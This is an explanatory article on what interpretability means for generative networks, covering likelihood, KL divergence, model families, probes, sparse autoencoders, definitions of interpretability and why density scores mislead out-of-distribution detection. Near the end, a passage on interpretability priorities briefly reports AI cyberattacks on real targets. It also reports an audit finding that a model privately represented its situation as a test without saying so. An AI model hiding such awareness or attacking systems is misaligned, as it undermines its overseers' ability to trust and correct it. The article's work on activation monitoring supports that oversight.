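# What interpretability means for trained generative networks, and how claims about it are tested

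## What is a generative network, and which parts of it could be understood?

A generative network is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples, usually so that it can produce new examples of the same kind. Most image generators are generative networks, and so are the language models behind chat assistants. *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) treats both as deep generative models, where "deep" means that the network has many layers. Interpretability is the effort to understand what such a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers often call a generative network interpretable, sometimes because its training favoured efficiency, stability or balance. The meaning of such a claim depends on which part of the network it concerns.

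### Learning a distribution from samples

A network receives each data point as a list of numbers. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) represents a colour image as an array of height by width by three, with one number for each of red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels is then a point with 786,432 coordinates. Researchers usually assume that the examples in a dataset are independent draws from some distribution p that nobody can write down. Training adjusts the network's weights (its learned numbers) until the network's distribution, q, is close to p.

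One might want to sample from q, which means drawing a new example from it, or to evaluate its density, which means computing q(x) at a given point x. The density is high where samples are concentrated and low where they are rare. For discrete data such as text, q(x) is a probability.

A distribution over a single number shows both operations. With probability 0.3, draw from a bell curve centred at −2; with probability 0.7, draw from one centred at 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Statisticians call this a mixture and write it as

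p(x) = 0.3 N(x; −2, 1) + 0.7 N(x; 3, 1).

We can sample from the distribution by tossing a weighted coin and drawing from the curve assigned to the result. Putting x into the formula gives the density at x, which is about 0.279 at 3, 0.120 at −2 and 0.019 at 0.

Sampling and evaluation are both easy here, but this isn't always the case. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025), a review of the theory, explains that with unlimited computation, anyone who can do one can do the other. With limited computation, some distributions are easy to sample from but cannot be evaluated efficiently, and others can be evaluated efficiently but are believed to be hard to sample from.

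### Likelihood, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The standard way to fit q uses density values. Given examples x₁, …, x_N, the log-likelihood of the model is

Σᵢ log q(xᵢ),

which rises as the model puts more density on the examples it was shown. Change the sign and average over draws from p instead of over the dataset, and the result is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Eₚ[log q(x)],

where Eₚ stands for the average over points drawn from p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value:

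KL(p ‖ q) = Eₚ[log p(x) − log q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p).

Here H(p) = −Eₚ[log p(x)] is the entropy of the data. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Since H(p) does not depend on the network, minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the expected log-likelihood. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states this as its first lemma. Training therefore does not require knowing p, only the average of −log q over the dataset.

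The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a model of the mixture misses the left-hand hump, so that q is just N(3, 1). With natural logarithms, its cross-entropy is about 5.2 and the entropy of the data is about 2.0, so KL(p ‖ q) is about 3.2. KL(q ‖ p) is only about 0.35, because nearly everything the model produces is quite plausible under p. Likelihood training minimizes KL(p ‖ q), which heavily penalizes missing part of the data, and so pushes a model to cover all of it.

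The weights enter the formulas only through the value q(x), so two networks with the same density everywhere have the same likelihood, even if their internal computations differ.

### The main families

A density must be non-negative and integrate to one. A network can easily output a non-negative number for each x, but making those numbers integrate to one requires adding them up over every possible image or sentence, which is usually infeasible. Many of the differences among generative networks come from how they get around this problem.

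In an energy-based model, the network computes an energy E(x), which is low for likely points. The density is exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all points. Z is intractable, so the density is too, but one can still compare two points because Z cancels in the ratio of their densities. Sampling normally takes many small corrective steps.

Autoregressive models cut the data into pieces and predict each piece from those before it:

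q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Most language models work this way, where the pieces are tokens (words or parts of words). At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities sum to one by construction. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text therefore gives the model's exact probability for the whole text. The drawback is that the model has to sample tokens one at a time.

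Normalizing flows start from simple random noise and pass it through a chain of invertible functions. To find the density of a data point, one runs the chain backwards and corrects for how much it stretched or squeezed space (the change-of-variables rule). *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) lists sampling and exact density evaluation as the two operations a flow provides. Because the functions must be invertible, designers can use only certain architectures.

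Variational autoencoders (VAEs) also start from random noise, a latent variable z with a simple distribution called the prior. A decoder network turns z into a distribution over data. The density of x is an average over every z that might have produced it, and this average is usually intractable. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution r(z | x) over plausible latents for each x, and the two networks train together to maximise

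E[log q(x | z)] − KL(r(z | x) ‖ prior(z)),

where the average is over z drawn from r. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the proposed latents near the prior. The whole expression never exceeds log q(x), so a VAE yields a lower bound on the log-density.

Lu calls diffusion models the driving force behind today's state-of-the-art systems. In these models, a fixed procedure adds noise to an example until only noise is left. The network learns to reverse this in small steps, and it generates new examples by running those steps from pure noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* groups diffusion models with VAEs, as models whose likelihood is available through a bound or an approximation. The several training methods in use are more similar than they seem. *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) derives denoising, score matching (learning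 the gradient of the log-density) and flow matching (learning the velocity that carries noise to data) from maximum likelihood alone.

A trained generative adversarial network (GAN) can draw samples but has no formula for their density, q(x). Its generator turns noise into samples while a discriminator learns to tell those samples from real data, and each trains against the other. If the discriminator were always the best possible, the generator would in effect be minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL.

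### Units, features and the tools for studying them

A network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output. Each hidden unit computes one of these numbers, and its value on a given input is the unit's activation. All the activations in a layer form a vector, h.

A feature is a property of the data that the network represents in these activations, often as a direction in the space of h rather than as a single unit. If v is such a direction, the product v · h measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of language models, says that a feature's activation should predict a concept and also affect what the network does with it. The survey uses directions because single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition,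 in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, though the survey treats this as a hypothesis in large language models.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from h, such as whether a word is a noun. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the property, but later layers may not use it.

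Ablation tests for use. The researcher replaces the activation of a unit, or of a group of units, with zero or with its average value, lets the rest of the computation run, and records the change in some score M:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement).

For a language model, M might be the log-probability of the correct next word. In a variant called activation patching, the replacement value usually comes from running the model on a different input.

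Both tools need a candidate to test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding candidates without naming them in advance. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. An encoder turns h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries should be zero, and a decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix D, weighted by z. Training minimises the average of

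‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty sums absolute values because the more natural choice, counting the non-zero entries, gives gradient descent no slope to follow. However, the SAE could reduce this sum without setting any entries to zero, by making every zⱼ smaller and the columns of D longer. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the columns at length one. The resulting directions are still only candidates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that good reconstruction alone does not establish an explanation and that each feature also needs causal validation.

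### Four things a claim can be about

The mixture from earlier has five numbers that anyone can read: two means, two spreads and one weight, which also determines the other weight. *Towards a data-driven model of hadronization using normalizing flows* (2023) describes a one-dimensional flow for modeling how particles form in high-energy collisions. The flow applies five transformations in a row. Each is a weighted sum of 500 cumulative Gaussian curves, and each curve has its own learned mean, variance and weight. That makes about 7,500 numbers for a distribution over a single variable.

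A flow can fit the mixture's curve as well as the mixture does. *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models* (2020) shows that in one dimension, a single layer of a simple type, with a suitable smooth non-linearity, can exactly transform one density that is positive everywhere into any other. If the 7,500-number flow has learned the mixture perfectly, is it as interpretable as the five-number formula?

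A claim about the density values applies equally to both models. Both give a density of 0.279 at 3 and 0.019 at 0, so a person can learn the same things from those values with either model.

In the mixture, the latent variable is the outcome of the coin toss, and a point at x = 0 came from the left-hand curve with probability 0.84. The flow's latent is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because the flow is an increasing function of one variable, that number equals the share of the distribution below x, which is about 0.29 at x = 0. The two latents have plain but different meanings here, and the flow's does not identify which hump a point belongs to.

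The models differ most in their internal computation. Raising the mixture's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the left-hand hump grow in proportion, but the flow need not contain any number that has this effect. The flow's individual parts are familiar Gaussian curves with means and variances, but from the second transformation onwards those means are positions on an axis that earlier transformations have already distorted. More generally, Moran and Aragam (2026) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that models with different parameters and completely different internal mechanisms can produce identical densities.

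The remaining part is the output behaviour as a whole. If a thousand samples are drawn from either model, about 300 will land around −2 and 700 around 3. One can establish this, and predict a similar split in the next thousand, without examining the model's internals. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, make a similar distinction between mechanistic interpretation, which explains how the operations inside an algorithm produce its answer, and functional interpretation, which concerns how the output relates to the input. Functional interpretation is also hard for large generative networks. Manduchi and colleagues observe that existing interpretability methods often suit these models badly, partly because the output is a whole image or text rather than a single label.

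Not every family has all four. A GAN has latents but provides no explicit density. An ordinary language model assigns an exact probability to any text, but it has no latent vector that determines the whole text, because new randomness enters as each token is sampled. People who call a language model interpretable must therefore mean its probabilities, its internal computation or its behaviour, and evidence about one of these may be of little help in understanding the others.

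## What does it mean to call such a network interpretable?

A complete claim that a network is interpretable specifies who understands which part of it, for what purpose, and how accurately. For example, the latent of the one-dimensional flow described earlier is useful to someone who wants to know what share of the distribution lies below a given point, but not to someone who wants to know which hump the point came from.

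Published claims often leave these details out. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature and concluded that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, which gave claims about it a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should specify a definition and show that the model meets it.

Lipton offered several definitions of interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but deep learning has no such guarantee. Post-hoc explanation instead supplies information about a finished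 model, such as a heat map or a list of similar examples, often without showing how the model works.

Simple-looking models do not always satisfy these definitions. A very deep decision tree can be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, so that weight can be misleading on its own.

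Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model gives a prediction for each input. His account needs some adaptation for generative networks. To simulate how an image generator produces one sample, a person would need the random numbers it used as well as its weights. Without the random numbers, a person could predict at most the distribution of the results.

Ten years later, the vocabulary is still unsettled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability ill-defined and adopts Lipton's three levels of transparency, but it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that people can scrutinise the path from input to output, not the training. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel points out that a machine-learning system contains both a procedure that guides the learning and one that results from it, and that researchers want transparency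 about each.

Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. People can have any of these without the others. Climate models, for example, accumulate local software fixes with no theoretical motive, and these can alter an algorithm that looks simple when described at a high level. Creel advises seeking whichever form is most useful for the task. Someone who wants to know why an image generator produced one strange picture may need the record of that run, including its random numbers, more than a general theory of diffusion.

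Interpretability depends on the audience as much as on the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present a system in terms that people understand. They argue that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system, a problem they call incompleteness. They also expect people's needs to vary with their expertise and how much time they have. A doctor at a bedside needs the reason for one decision quickly, while a scientist may spend days looking for general patterns. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a developer and a regulator who read the same plot carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions.

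In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif asks whether opacity belongs to AI systems or to the situation of the people facing them. On the relational view, opacity depends on both. The reader affects whether an account makes the model understandable, but not whether the account is true of the model.

### Generation and understanding

How much of a generative model has to be right depends on what the model is for. Moran and Aragam describe data x as an unknown function f applied to latents z. In their genetics example, x lists the activity of many genes in a cell and each entry of z stands for a biological process. Switching on one entry changes the activity of the genes involved in that process.

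Most research on these models has focused on generation, which means estimating the density accurately or producing realistic samples. Understanding, in Moran and Aragam's sense, requires good estimates of z and f. They compare this distinction to the old one in statistics between modelling for prediction and modelling for inference. A biologist can treat the model as a black box when generating realistic artificial cells to test software, but needs the correct latents to learn which process a drug disturbs. A better fit to the data may not provide them, since different pairs of z and f can produce the same density.

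Recovering the correct latents also presupposes that a correct set exists. In simulated data, the researcher chose the factors and knows them. For photographs or English prose, the complete list of factors is often unclear, so anyone who claims to have recovered them needs to specify which ones.

### Three standards, and how they come apart

One can judge an account of a generative network by at least three standards.

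- **Prediction:** people who have the account can predict what the model will do.
- **Latents:** the model's latents match the true factors behind the data.
- **Mechanism:** the account correctly describes the computation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing directly whether people can predict a model's behavior. In one test, people see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, they also see the output and try to identify what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

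In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) address the mechanism standard. They argue that explanatory faithfulness, their term for how well an explanation fits a model, is well defined. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes through a mechanism, and could be shown false by a test.

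A model can meet some of these standards and fail the others. For example, a lookup table might store a thousand photographs of faces and produce a "new" image by choosing a row at random. One sentence is enough to describe this computation correctly. From it we can predict that every output will be one of the thousand photographs, each with probability 1 in 1,000. But the only latent is the row number. If the rows are in random order, that number has nothing to do with pose, lighting or age, so the table fails the latent standard.

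Now suppose a model's encoder accurately reads pose, lighting and age from any photograph and stores each in its own named latent, but its decoder uses none of them and builds the image pixel by pixel from fresh randomness. A probe would confirm that the latents match the true factors. But it would be false to say that the pose latent sets the pose in the generated image. Anyone who relied on that claim would predict that changing the latent turns the head, when in fact the change would make the head no more likely to turn.

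The third example is a complete printout of a language model with a billion weights and every operation it performs. The printout describes the computation without error, so it meets the mechanism standard. But producing one token takes roughly a billion multiplications, and a person doing one per second without rest would need about 32 years, so the printout is useless for prediction by hand. A shorter account would help, but it would have to leave things out, and someone would then have to show that the omissions do not matter.

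### Disentangled, sparse, controllable, explainable

Several other words often stand in for "interpretable", although each describes something different.

In a disentangled representation, each latent changes with one factor of variation. The idle latents in the face model are perfectly disentangled, but they do not help explain how the model draws faces. People can also understand latents that are not disentangled. If a model of rectangles has one latent for height plus width and another for height minus width, each latent mixes two factors, yet anyone who knows the formulas can understand both.

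Sparsity measures how few of a model's weights or units are non-zero. It often makes a model easier to step through, which is why Lipton connects it with simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat it as a proxy that should be used to measure interpretability only after experiments with people have supported that use. They also ask how to compare models that are sparse in different ways, such as one that uses few features and one that uses few stored examples.

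A model is controllable if people can reliably get the output they ask for. An illustrator who types "add snow" and gets snow every time controls an image generator without knowing what happens inside it. The lookup table is the reverse case, since its user understands it fully but can get only the pictures already stored in it.

In its weaker sense, "explainable" means that some method can produce an explanation after the fact. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second learns to imitate the explanations human players gave for their own moves. The second model's explanations may be plausible without describing how the first model chose its move.

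The stronger use comes from philosophy of science. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are explainable in the same sense as any other scientific phenomenon. According to Prasetya's summary in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, they survey four influential accounts of explanation and find that none of them makes complexity relevant to whether something counts as an explanation. On one account, explaining an event means deriving it from laws and starting conditions, however many steps that takes. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" for the further step of making an explanation easier for people to understand. On their view, the billion-weight printout is an explanation that still needs interpretation. Prasetya replies that they left out a fifth account, on which good explanations unify many phenomena under few patterns, and that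 complexity does matter there.

### Does a labelled node mean anything?

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* disputes the view, held by many people, that probabilistic models with named variables are interpretable by nature. A standard example of such a model has nodes for season, rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement, with arrows from causes to effects. The model's calculations don't use these names, so replacing "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings would leave its answers unchanged, but a reader could no longer tell what it was about. The same equations could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep.

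For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting internal quantities to things in the world, and a label is only a claim that such a connection exists. Checking that a node named "tree" tracks trees takes the same work as it would for an unnamed unit in a neural network.

A commenter on the post accepted the main point but thought the title was too strong, because size also matters. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs five thousand, the smaller model is easier to understand. If the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, the difference matters little in practice. Another objection was that a probabilistic model comes with a known inference procedure, whereas discovering that a neural network carries out Bayesian inference over some large set of variables would be real progress, even if nobody could say what the variables stood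 for. In Creel's terms, knowing the procedure is a gain in functional transparency, but it leaves open what the variables mean.

Another reply, specific to generative models, is that one can intervene on a node, generate new data and look at what changed. If setting an unnamed latent to a high value repeatedly puts trees in the pictures, that is evidence that the latent represents trees. Wentworth answered that people can intervene on neural networks too, which is true, and some neural networks, such as GANs, are themselves generative models. He added that in large systems a single node is often the wrong thing to change. The commenter who had raised the point replied that we could see this in a generative model's output too, since changing the wrong node might alter only a small patch of the image or make the whole image unrealistic.

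The reply is persuasive where people can recognise the output. The method would immediately expose the idle latents in the face model. It helps less with the pavement model once the names are removed, because the generated data are also just values of unnamed variables. The method needs at least some variables that people already understand, such as pixels, words or known genes. It also requires many samples, since a latent that adds trees to ten landscapes might do something else to portraits.

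### An explicit definition for a single weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, call a non-zero weight interpretable if a short description can identify when it matters, across the whole range of text the model trained on. This definition is precise enough for a computer to apply. They study transformers, the usual architecture for language models, including some in which training forces most weights to zero.

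The researchers first set a single weight to zero and record how much the model's next-token predictions change at each position in a body of text. A separate language model is then given the passages with the largest changes and generates rules that might cover them. Each rule f is a short computer function that returns true or false at every position, with a one-line description in English. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, zeroing one weight changed the predictions mostly around speech words such as "called" and "shouted".

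The scoring uses the model's cross-entropy under four conditions:

- A, with the weight intact;
- B, with the weight removed everywhere;
- C, with the weight active only where f is true;
- D, with the weight active only where f is false.

Removing the weight does damage equal to B − A. Two quantities measure how much of it each partial restoration repairs:

recovery = (B − C) / (B − A)

inverse = (B − D) / (B − A)

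The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. If A is 2.000, B is 2.010, C is 2.002 and D is 2.009, then recovery is 0.8 and inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.8. The weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions.

The limit on positions is essential because a rule that is true everywhere has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, which is a perfect score for a description with no content. Measuring the inverse as well as recovery can add information in a transformer because the computation at one position affects later ones. If the effects at different positions simply added up, the two quantities would always sum to 1, and the inverse would add nothing.

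A rule could also fit chance features of the text used to choose it, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim choose the rule on one portion of text and test it on others. By their strictest measure, a larger share of non-zero weights passes in the sparse models than in the dense ones.

This definition specifies every term of the relation. The part is one weight, the audience is anyone who can read a short rule, the purpose is to know when the weight matters, and the threshold sets the accuracy. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that the definition is narrow. A reader may know that a weight matters near speech words without knowing which continuations it makes more likely.

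In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) assess the hidden units of language models rather than their weights, and they use a different criterion. They describe these units as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". A weight could pass Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test while the unit it feeds into fails this one, so percentages from the two projects would not be comparable.

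### From complete explanations to useful ones

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards the most demanding version of the mechanism standard. Its main aim was to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact to produce behaviour (Lindsey, 2026). In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Smith, Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

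Lindsey's reasons concern what interpretability is for. Developers monitor language models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out, but newer models can solve more problems without writing it out, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates particular incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, to find out what led a model to act as it did. Neither task requires an account of the whole network.

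A tool from the same company shows what a partial account can look like. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods. In an audit of the model Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped to reveal cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. This is useful to an auditor even if the descriptions leave most of the computation unexplained.

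Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for keeping the larger aim. They object to explaining AI systems piece by piece, because they think safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful than most about understanding the pieces. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In InceptionV1, an early image network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret after later improvements in architecture, with no change in model size or training data. He presents his wider claim about large models as a working hypothesis. If it holds, large networks may be decomposable in Lipton's sense, but people would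 still have to work out how billions of understandable neurons act together.

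## Can people read meaning from the density a model assigns?

The density a generative network assigns to an input can mislead people about how typical or realistic that input is, even when the density is exactly right. Density looks like the easiest part of the network to understand because it is a single number for each input, and people naturally take a higher number to mean a more typical example. If that were correct, a classifier could refuse to label any picture whose density was too low, on the grounds that the training data contained nothing similar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this proposal to a 1994 paper by Bishop. Two short calculations show how it can fail.

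### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1. Now record y = x² instead. Squaring is reversible on this interval, so y carries the same information as x. The probability that y is below t equals the probability that x is below √t, which is √t. Differentiating gives the density of y:

p(y) = 1 / (2√y).

The points x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 had equal densities. Squaring moves them to y = 0.01 and y = 0.81, where the densities are 5 and about 0.56, so the first point is now nine times as dense as the second. This happens because squaring pushes points near 0 closer together and spreads out those near 1, and density measures how crowded the points are.

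Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this rule. They argue that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detection method should classify each point the same way under any reversible change of coordinates. Density fails this requirement because, for almost any set of scores assigned to the points, they can construct a change of coordinates that turns those scores into the densities. Another change makes all the densities equal. The one-dimensional flow described earlier is such a change for the two-humped mixture, because the flow's latent is uniform.

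Le Lan and Dinh point out that even pixel values, which might seem the natural coordinates for pictures, depend on the camera's sensor and on later processing. They also construct an example in which pixel coordinates give the wrong answer. Their image consists almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. The near-black pixels are about a thousand times as common but are spread over a thousand times the volume of colour space, so both kinds have a density of about 0.001. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a perfect density model picks out a particular dark grey that is hard to distinguish from the black.

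Language models assign probabilities to discrete text, so this exact argument does not apply to them. But Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar problem arises because the probabilities depend on choices such as how to divide text into tokens.

### The densest point may never be sampled

The second calculation uses a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. At distance r from the centre, its log-density is

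log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − r²/2,

which is highest at the centre, where r = 0. But r² is the sum of d squared random numbers, each with an average of 1, so its average is d and its standard deviation is √(2d). For a 32 by 32 colour image, d is 3,072. Samples then have r² of about 3,072, give or take 78, and lie about 55 units from the centre. Their log-density is lower than the centre's by d/2, or 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm). The centre is therefore denser than an ordinary sample by a factor of about one followed by 667 zeros, yet nobody will ever draw a sample near it. The volume of a thin shell grows as r to the power d − 1, and this growth outweighs the falling density until r reaches √(d − 1).

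*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a similar case in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. The model assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but researchers never saw the model generate one.

They therefore proposed checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, where −log q(x) is close to its average value. A density can then be suspiciously high or suspiciously low. Their test averages −log q(x) over a batch of inputs and sets the cut-off by resampling held-out data. It detected foreign data in several hard cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied greatly between types of model. It also cannot detect foreign data whose log-densities resemble those of the training data. The test still depends on the choice of coordinates,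 since Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing them can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

### Foreign images with higher densities

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They reported density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ q(x) divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 coordinates, the average log density of the house numbers was about 2,290 nats higher.

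A Glow model trained on clothing pictures likewise scored its own test images at 2.958 bits per dimension and handwritten digits at 1.833, where a lower score means higher density. An autoregressive model and a VAE also assigned higher density to the unfamiliar images in both pairings. The effect was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10.

In parallel work, Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, looked for the same behaviour in GANs, which provide no density formula. Their generators turned a latent z of 100 numbers into an image of 3,072, so the possible outputs form a surface of at most 100 dimensions within the space of all images. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the generator at z, the density on that surface is

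p(x) = p(z) / √det(JᵀJ).

The denominator measures how much the generator stretches a small patch of latent space. The formula needs the z that produced the image, which is unknown for a photograph. Krusinga and colleagues therefore computed log-densities for many generated images and trained a regressor network to predict them from the images alone.

They ran two sanity checks. First, the regressor gave training and unseen test images very similar spreads of log-density, which suggested that the model had not simply memorised its data. Second, the lowest-density images among 50,000 generated ones were badly malformed, so a very low density identified some of the generator's failures.

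High densities were harder to interpret. For a GAN trained on handwritten digits, the test images with the highest densities were all 1s. Krusinga and colleagues then removed every 1 from the training set, and the 1s still had the highest densities. With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the regressor assigned higher densities to handwritten digits than to most CIFAR-10 images. Images of 1s are mostly black and closely resemble one another pixel by pixel, so they form a tight cluster. Such a cluster can have a very high density and still contain little of the total probability, because its volume is tiny.

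The comparison between digits and photographs is the weaker part of this evidence. Strictly, a digit that the CIFAR-10 generator cannot produce has no density on the generator's surface, so its score is the regressor's extrapolation. But Glow, which computes exact densities, also assigns higher densities to simple images from other datasets.

### Why simple images come out ahead

Rearranging the formula for KL divergence gives part of the explanation. For any dataset with distribution r,

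average of log q over r = −H(r) − KL(r ‖ q).

A foreign dataset can therefore score well despite a large KL divergence from the model if its own entropy H(r) is low enough. If the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian is a perfect model of some data, and the foreign data come from the same Gaussian shrunk to a tenth of its width, the foreign points average about 1,521 nats more log density than the model's own samples, even though the model has no estimation error. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) approaches the problem through entropy, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) continues that line of work.

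This shows that a perfect model could assign higher density to images from another dataset, but not that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would do so for house numbers. If the two distributions do not overlap, the correct density for a house number is zero, and the high density the model assigns is an error. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest random noise in the pictures would make the distributions overlap. The correct density would then be positive, but it could still be extremely small.

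Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to what flows learn. Each layer in the flows they studied keeps some pixels unchanged, uses them to predict the others, subtracts the prediction and rescales the remainder. When the prediction is accurate, the remainder is small, so the layer can magnify it without making the latents implausible, and magnifying it raises the density. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer trained on clothing can also predict the pixels of a digit, especially in large patches of one colour.

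Likelihood training does little to stop a model from assigning high density to foreign images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that a model can be altered to assign arbitrarily high density to any finite list of foreign images without changing its density on any training image. The architecture and training procedure therefore affect which foreign images receive high density. The researchers found that flows could assign lower density to a particular foreign dataset when explicitly trained to do so. They also restricted the networks that make the predictions inside each layer. A flow trained on clothing then assigned higher density to clothing than to digits, but the change did not fully solve the problem for a flow trained on faces.

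*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) suggests that the preference for simple images extends well beyond flows. Five types of model, including diffusion and autoregressive models, all ranked smooth, compressible CIFAR-10 images above busy, textured ones. Three of the models kept this order after retraining on only the tenth of the training images with the lowest density. Two of those three still ranked images in a recognisably similar order after training on a single complex image. One complex image contains almost no evidence that simple images are common, so much of the preference in that experiment must come from the models.

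### Measuring density in a learned representation

If measuring density over pixels causes the problem, measuring it over the latent vector z might help. Krusinga and colleagues retrained their GANs with an extra network that had to recover z from the image, which was meant to give the latent space more structure. A new regressor then predicted the density of z instead of the density of the image. The digits with the highest predicted density were now varied, and the CIFAR-10 model ranked CIFAR-10 images above handwritten digits. The top CIFAR-10 images had large, clear objects, while low-ranked ones included a car with its hood open and aeroplanes against a green sky.

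These rankings are closer to what people would expect, but they don't measure the density the model assigns to an image, because the regressor ignores the stretching factor. The density of a Gaussian z depends only on its distance from the centre, so the score predicts how close an image's latent lies to the origin. Most samples from a 100-dimensional Gaussian, however, lie about 10 units away. Another GAN could also produce equally good images from differently arranged latents. Krusinga and colleagues judged the improvement by inspecting examples and histograms, and did not study how well people could use the scores.

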